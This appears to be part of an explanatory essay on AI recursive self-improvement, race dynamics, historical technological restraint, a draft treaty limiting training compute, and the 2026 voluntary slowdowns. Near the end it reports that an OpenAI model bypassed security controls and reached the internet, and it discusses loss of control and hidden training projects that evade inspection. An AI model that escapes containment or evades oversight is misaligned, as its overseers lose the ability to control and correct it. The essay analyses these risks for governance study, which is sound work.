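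METR also had to work out whether AI caused the change. Faster growth in training compute did not explain it. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought they could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes deserve serious consideration because earlier accelerations had them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

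Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the guesses were accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the work overall gets done only 1.85 times as fast.

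Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when the company makes two years' worth of ordinary progress in one, AI is responsible for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend looks likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In August 2026 the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. The figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

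Anthropic gave later estimates in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. On 9 November, it stated in the card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model, while the filing relies on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A company that waited for benchmark results would notice an acceleration only after the research behind it was over. But relying on expectations makes the announcement a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough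 for anyone else to assess it.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The pace of progress can double without a runaway. When AI first takes over part of the research, progress speeds up once, and it can slow down again if r is too low. More people and more chips can also speed it up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, so no AI company has yet had to show what its models could do for research with fixed resources.

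Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and asked how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. The loop would sustain itself if each point added at least 15%. They estimated from engineers' reports of their own gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, which puts a × r in the model above at about 0.6.

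Self-reports are weak evidence, as METR's experiments showed. If engineers overestimate their gains, the loop is weaker than 0.6. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that the return has been increasing, and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an a × r of 0.1 to 0.2. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, its models succeeded without human help about 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the whole period. Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on METR's standard coding tasks that would take a person three hours, so real research is evidently much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest.

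The OpenAI figure measures how long AI can work alone, so it leaves out how much AI speeds up the people it works with, which accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of the day. OpenAI's records, the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues and METR's finding can therefore all be accurate. A company could double its pace with AI that cannot finish a long task by itself, and the loop producing that gain would still die down if the supply of new chips stopped growing.

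Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of accelerating progress, but METR reported one in November, based largely on models that Anthropic had not released. The change is harder to see in public models alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will take over the remaining parts of research as readily as it took over the easier ones.

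The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that self-improvement leads to an explosion. According to a summary on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, they argue that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more in research spending than the last. They conclude from their own model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out. Ideas get harder to find in every version of the growth equation with β above zero, including the one with r = 1.2 that runs away when AI does all the work. To prevent an explosion, the research needed for each step would have to grow faster than AI's ability to do research.

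Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects that ability to rise very suddenly. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at. In both, a persistent worker can find many easy gains by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and can check whether an idea works. He calculates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

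The comparison holds best for tasks like making a training program run faster, where a computer can test the result in minutes. It is weaker for designing a large new model. A program can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing whether a training method works at full scale requires paying for a large experiment and waiting for it to finish. A researcher who does 50 weeks of thinking in one week still has to wait just as long for that experiment.

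Even where results are quick to check, AI has not always done well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. Each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR had six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Newer models may well do better, but Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest why such results are hard to extrapolate. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low ones. If AI likewise makes the easier improvements, rapid early progress is poor evidence that it can make the harder ones.

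### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge twice described what people would see if the Singularity never happened. In his 1993 version, chip design would stall, and computers would process sound and images superbly but never "wake up," as he put it.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which the Singularity fails to happen because people never learn to write software that makes full use of their machines. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Attempts at total automation end in disaster, as when a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same point. Demand for better chips falls because nobody can use them, so chip progress slows before it meets any physical barrier. Data storage is among the last technologies to stagnate, which leaves people with enormous databases and no software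 that can exploit them. By 2040, the Singularity still has not happened. Vinge nevertheless thought the Singularity was the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

The record up to late 2026 looks very different. Companies are buying AI chips as fast as they can, and the software that Vinge expected to be missing now exists as language models that learn from huge collections of text. People still direct software development, as he predicted for a world without a Singularity, but AI agents write a growing part of the code. His hardware forecast is harder to judge from the growth in total compute, because some of that growth comes from buying more chips rather than making them faster.

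His mechanism could still set in later. If AI companies kept doubling their compute for smaller and smaller gains, investors would eventually stop funding them, and chip development would slow for lack of customers. Early signs would include the rising cost of progress that Garicano and Imas describe, and OpenAI's 15-minute figure if it stayed the same for years. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but Infobae reports that its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and were not confident.

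Neither of Vinge's descriptions covers a future in which AI becomes very capable but its self-improvement loop never sustains itself. In that future, software would improve every year through more chips and research, without a sudden break.

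## Does competition make the Singularity inevitable?

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so compelling that someone will always take it.
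3. A law or custom against an advance therefore only ensures that someone else gets it first.
4. If superhuman machines are possible, enough of these advances will lead to them.

The third step works well against a ban in one country but less well against a worldwide ban, because it assumes that "someone else" can ignore the law. Vinge must therefore be predicting that no worldwide ban would hold, which is a claim about politics rather than technology.

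Some people who might have to make such decisions do reason as he expected. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US military would not try to prevent the creation of human-level or smarter AI, since doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first.

### Inevitability without a race, and with one

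Bostrom proposed a more general claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. He suggested that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. The conjecture does not depend on competition. Even if nobody prioritizes a technology, progress in other fields may make it easy enough to develop with very little effort.

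AI software illustrates the problem this poses for a ban. The lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that it becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year. Even at that rate, a project would need only about one fifty-eighth as much computing power after ten years, so inspectors would have to find much smaller projects. Banning research as well would slow these gains, but the ban would have to cover a lot of ordinary computer science.

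Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued. Advocates of prevention hope for the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it is compatible with a delay of centuries. And Bostrom noted that people who obtain a capability may not use it. A civilisation could learn how to build a superhuman mind and never build one, in which case Vinge's Singularity would not happen.

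Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, gives competition a much larger role. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology. He was responding to an old objection that technology doesn't determine history because it only gives people options. In his view, many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

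Japan's experience with guns fits his account. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country at peace and largely closed to foreigners, gunmaking declined for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades. It could neglect guns only while no one with better ones threatened it.

The pressure to adopt new technology also changes over time. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt it to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how much they compete. If they are right, governments that felt safer would be under less pressure to race. Their research is about adoption, and most countries rely on technology invented abroad. A government that copies a foreign weapon already knows that it works and that its owners can control it,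 but nobody could know this about the first superhuman machine.

Chalmers was more cautious than Vinge. In 2010 he argued that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence "absent defeaters", meaning unless something kept people or machines from using their abilities. Defeaters could be circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. They could also be motivational, if people did not want to build smarter machines or if someone used legal, financial or military means to stop them. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle, but he did not find it obvious that active prevention could work indefinitely.

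The process could also stop after people had built a machine somewhat smarter than themselves, because the machine might realise that creating a still smarter successor was not in its interests. A single machine that badly wanted successors could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but existing machines might be able to control one that came later. Vinge's conclusion holds only if competition overcomes all these kinds of reluctance.

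### When is racing the best choice?

Suppose two countries can each race to build superhuman AI or hold back. The table shows one country's payoff for each outcome, and the other's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this situation, which Vinge had in mind, a prisoner's dilemma.

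His conclusion depends on valuing racing alone at 4. Suppose instead that a country racing alone would probably lose control of its machine, so that racing alone is worth only 1. Mutual restraint is then stable, because a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and only 1 by racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three.

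If a lone racer gets 4 when it keeps control and nothing when it loses control, the expected payoff of 1 in this example implies a 75% chance of losing control. But mutual restraint becomes stable once that chance is above 25%.

But the two countries may disagree about the risk. If one believes the chance of losing control is 5%, it expects racing alone to be worth 3.8 and will race whatever its rival does. The other country then does better by racing too, however worried it is. One optimistic country can therefore start a race that everyone else wanted to avoid, which is a good reason to take Vinge's argument seriously even if most governments come to fear superintelligence.

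Restraint can also survive in the original game if the countries play it repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. A country that races first gets 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, it gains nothing by racing first. The threat of retaliation could help restrain the long series of advances leading up to superhuman AI, as long as each country can see what the other is doing. It would not prevent the final advance if whoever made it won permanently, because the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate.

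### More teams and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) models a race already under way between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0, which guarantees disaster, to 1, which guarantees a safe result. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

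Suppose that each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and that no team knows even its own skill. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams choose complete safety, but four teams choose only 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk to get ahead. A lower μ also reduces safety, because small differences in skill are easier to overcome by taking risks.

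*Racing to the precipice* also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another. If two teams know both skill levels, the leader limits its safety level to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, because its rival would gamble on overtaking it if it were more careful. With μ at 2 and e at 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from zero to about 42%, because the leader often has only a small lead.

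The repeated game involves a different kind of information, because restraint there depends on each side seeing what the other does. Knowing whether a rival is keeping an agreement helps, while knowing exactly how close it is to winning may encourage risk-taking. The race model also gives teams no way to agree to stop, so they can use information only to race. *AI race*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference page, warns against concluding that secrecy is good, since a culture of secrecy could make it harder for rival teams to trust one another. It adds that public leaders who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest may make cooperation less likely.

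The model cannot show whether a race is inevitable, because it assumes that every team takes part and that one of them wins. It does suggest that teams have more reason to want to leave a race when it has many competitors. But an agreement is also harder to reach when more teams have to sign it.

### Technologies that people held back

Vinge's second step is a generalisation about what people do with useful technology. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected possible counterexamples, including human cloning, geoengineering, some medical research and new recreational drugs. She found the genetic modification of people especially notable because countries have barely pursued it, without needing an explicit agreement to hold back, even though it might make them more competitive.

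Cases like these are relevant to AI only if people gave up something they had a strong reason to want. It also matters whether others could detect a violation and how much people lost by holding back.

| Technology | Visibility of a violation | Cost of holding back | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human germline editing | Low | Low so far | Low so far |
| Biological weapons | Low | Low for nuclear powers | Moderate |
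| Nuclear weapons | High | High for threatened states | High |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High | Moderate, then low | Low |

Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Outsiders knew about the experiment largely because he wanted them to, so we cannot be sure that nobody else has tried it.

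This case is relevant to Vinge's argument because improving the human intellect through biology was one of his four routes to the Singularity. But intelligence depends on a huge number of genetic variants, and editing a few of them would achieve little. Even a successful programme would take about twenty years to produce its first adult researchers. Governments have therefore not yet had to turn down a large or quick advantage. Restraint may also be weakening, since the American company Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

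Biological weapons are the clearest example of one country going ahead after another stopped. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The treaty had no routine inspections, and the Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

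Vinge's third step describes this case well, except that the Soviet Union gained very little from the violation. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, germs are hard to control in war, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Americans lost so little by holding back that they did not restart their own programme even after they learned of the Soviet one. A rival with a secret superhuman AI might be much harder to ignore.

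Restraint on nuclear weapons came only after someone had built them. Work that starts from fear of a rival can also continue after the reason for the fear has gone. American scientists began work on the bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944, American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on grounds of conscience.

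The later history is more encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Enrichment plants and test explosions are difficult to hide, and many countries could rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. But the spread of nuclear weapons was limited only after the first country had built them. If a single superhuman AI is enough to bring about the Singularity, limiting how many are built afterward would not prevent it.

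The effort to save the ozone layer was the most successful of these cases. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, which were mainly used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again, air-monitoring stations helped scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. However, manufacturers had found substitutes, and the chemicals offered no military advantage. Superhuman AI has no equally attractive substitute, unless weaker AI can provide most of the same benefits.

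Restraint has also failed when the temptation was strong. In 1899 the major European powers agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used gas in battle that September.

People do not take every advantage that technology offers. But none of the successful cases of restraint combines a large, immediate advantage with violations that are easy to hide, and none involves general-purpose automation, which was Vinge's subject. AI currently offers a large advantage, but the data centres that train the leading models are expensive and hard to hide. In that respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than biological ones, at least until better software makes small projects dangerous. There is therefore some reason to think restraint is possible, but little reason to expect it.

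### From "No" to a worldwide halt

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity could not be avoided. He called humanity a "socially competitive race" and thought that no deliberate action could greatly delay the Singularity, and that trying would only make humanity more likely to destroy itself first. He also thought avoiding it was undesirable. He expected superintelligent minds to be better than humans at working out what is good and more likely to act on it, and he wrote that if humanity's interests conflicted with the Singularity, he would side with the Singularity.

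In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

People still compete as they did in 1998. The biggest change since then is in what Yudkowsky thinks the winner would get. If he and Soares are right, building superintelligence kills everyone, including the winner, so a country gains nothing by racing, whether or not its rival does. A government that believed this would have no reason to try to build superintelligence first, but a very strong reason to stop anyone from building it.

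Yudkowsky's change of mind doesn't show that a halt would work. A person can call for one while thinking it unlikely, and governments that consider his estimate of the danger far too high may still see an advantage worth racing for. But it does point to the weakest part of Vinge's argument, the assumption that the last advance benefits whoever makes it, just as earlier ones did. Vinge himself gave a reason to doubt this when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the country that built it would not gain a better tool than its rivals had, and competition would give a well-informed government no reason to build one.

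The best defence of Vinge is that nobody may know which step is the final one. He expected the event to surprise perhaps even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters. Competitors could each keep making profitable improvements, without intending to create a superhuman mind, until one of them did. The Singularity could plausibly happen this way, but only if competitors cannot recognise the danger in time or cannot agree on a safe place to stop. Competition makes both problems harder to solve, but not impossible.

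## Can laws, treaties or pauses prevent or delay it?

Competitors who want to avoid the Singularity need a stopping point that all of them can recognise. A policy that sets one has to define what it forbids, and governments need a way to detect violations. They also have to enforce the rule abroad, or the work may move to a country that allows it. And the policy has to last, even though better methods can make the forbidden system cheaper to build every year.

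The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo. Because the ban is conditional, people who hope for great benefits from superintelligence can still support it. But the Statement does not explain how to detect secret work or deal with a country that refuses to join, so its supporters may disagree about the practical steps.

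In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police AI companies, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. An American law could stop American companies, but companies elsewhere would continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These figures are for reaching the level of today's best AI, and superintelligence might take much longer.

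### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty that would hold off superintelligence for decades if necessary. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a system, so the treaty limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

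| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By then, developers had made 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, since many are public and can't be recalled. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. They also wanted a margin in case methods improve.

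Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips but would need permission to move them. A cluster of 16 can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but needs two years to reach 10^24, so a forbidden run on unregistered chips would be impractical.

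Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips from their size and power use, and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. However, China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

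The treaty allows old models to keep running, so inspectors would also need to distinguish this from training new ones. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to check that it matches. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips with reliable built-in monitoring are two to five years away, so at first the treaty would depend on foreign inspectors working inside data centres.

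The most controversial part is a ban on research into better methods for training general AI. The treaty exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also allow only approved techniques in medium-sized training runs, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of secret research.

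The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each could veto decisions. They would also keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence services. Members would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, though they saw no political will for it. They also warned that once existing AI could do much of the research itself, controlling training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control how people use the models they already have. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research work in August 2026 makes this warning more urgent, though it doesn't show that Claude could continue the work alone. A government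 with such a model could also run a secret project with fewer people, and so fewer potential whistleblowers.

### How long would a compute limit hold?

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP to train today. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, the same system will take 10^26/g^t FLOP after t years. The table shows how this affects the treaty.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after four years | Time this would take on 16 H100s | Years until the system needs less than 10^24 FLOP |
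|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 × 10^25 | 40 years | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 8 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10^22 | 1 week | 2 |

At 3 times a year, the system still slightly exceeds the upper limit after four years. At 6 times a year, someone could train it in eight weeks on a cluster small enough not to require registration.

Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3 times a year, but the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5 to 10, depending on what they measure. An average can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance like that could use up about two years of the treaty's safety margin with little warning.

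The calculation assumes that research continues at its old pace despite the treaty. Research would probably slow down even without a ban on it, because researchers need large amounts of compute to test new methods.

Governments could also lower the limits over time. The treaty lets its technical director do this immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. But if efficiency tripled every year, keeping the same protection would mean cutting the largest cluster allowed without registration to a third of its size each year, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors might struggle to find a cluster of 100 chips, and they would have no realistic chance of finding every chip. Scher and colleagues accept that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and think that monitoring them would be wrong even if it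 were possible.

Under a stricter treaty, governments could dismantle existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that left the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would end most uses of today's AI. It would also give little protection once a few leftover chips were enough to train a dangerous system.

How long the treaty would work therefore depends mostly on the ban on research. If the ban reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the upper limit would hold for about eleven years instead of four. To prevent superintelligence permanently, the ban would have to nearly stop such progress. But Scher and colleagues want the ban to last only until researchers have learned to build superintelligence safely, so a treaty that eventually stopped working might still achieve its purpose.

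### Would a ban be worth its costs?

The treaty would let two governments decide who may own large numbers of AI chips, inspect the data that companies train on, and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power.

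This reply assumes that superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is a century away, the treaty would impose surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that nobody alive today would see. If no one could control superintelligence, which is what Scher and colleagues mainly fear, its owners would not gain that power. The case for the treaty would then depend on whether it makes human extinction less likely, and people who doubt that danger have good reason to reject the surveillance.

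A ban may also help whoever breaks it, as Vinge warned. When careful developers stop, a secret project that would have come third can take the lead. The risk depends on how many chips the violator can hide. At today's efficiency, training a system with 10^26 FLOP would take about four months on 10,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies could probably find. It would take more than three years on 1,000 chips, which they might miss. But if efficiency tripled each year, then two years later 1,000 chips could train the same system in about four months. The objection is therefore fairly weak when a ban begins and grows stronger if research continues.

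Finally, a long ban would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The treaty would allow people to keep using existing models and could make exceptions for medical technology, but it would rule out any further benefits that a more capable general system could bring.

How long a delay would be justified depends heavily on the size of the danger, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. Eliminating a 10% chance of extinction would justify a delay of about 13 years.

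Scher and colleagues use a 10% risk to argue for their treaty, but on these assumptions that risk would not justify a ban lasting decades. A longer ban makes sense if the risk is higher, if superintelligence would save fewer lives, or if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### What did the slowdowns of 2026 achieve?

AI companies had made promises about slowing down before any government required it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, reported that by June the company was promising to slow down only if every rival did the same. These changes support Vinge's view of competition, since a company that makes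 such a promise alone has the most to lose by keeping it when its rivals are close behind.

In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains that "pacing" means controlling when developers in one country, or anywhere, build AI above a certain level of capability.

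Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that these governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not want to stop training.

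Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed with him, while President Trump was sceptical. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that Nvidia would receive fewer orders if developers trained fewer models.

That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security controls and gained access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

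Anthropic's delay was more limited. On 30 November, it announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety research was exempt.

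Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. The median estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The model is uncertain, but its forecasts show that delaying one training run can delay overall progress by much less.

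Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches notes that both the original training date and the new one come from Anthropic. The newsletter believes that something did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit independent evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither has given them the full access that "employee-like" implied, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

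There is also evidence that a company will sometimes accept a larger loss. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back the release of its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote that this probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. Delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model in its own research.

Companies can therefore slow some of their own work for weeks or months, even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They may not be able to stop for years, because the disadvantage would grow as rivals caught up. We can learn little from the pauses of 2026 about whether a singularity can be prevented, because both companies intended to continue.

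### From voluntary pauses to law

Competitors may not be legally free to agree to slow down. UA.News reports that such an agreement could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A law requiring a slowdown would avoid this problem and also bind companies that did not want to take part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

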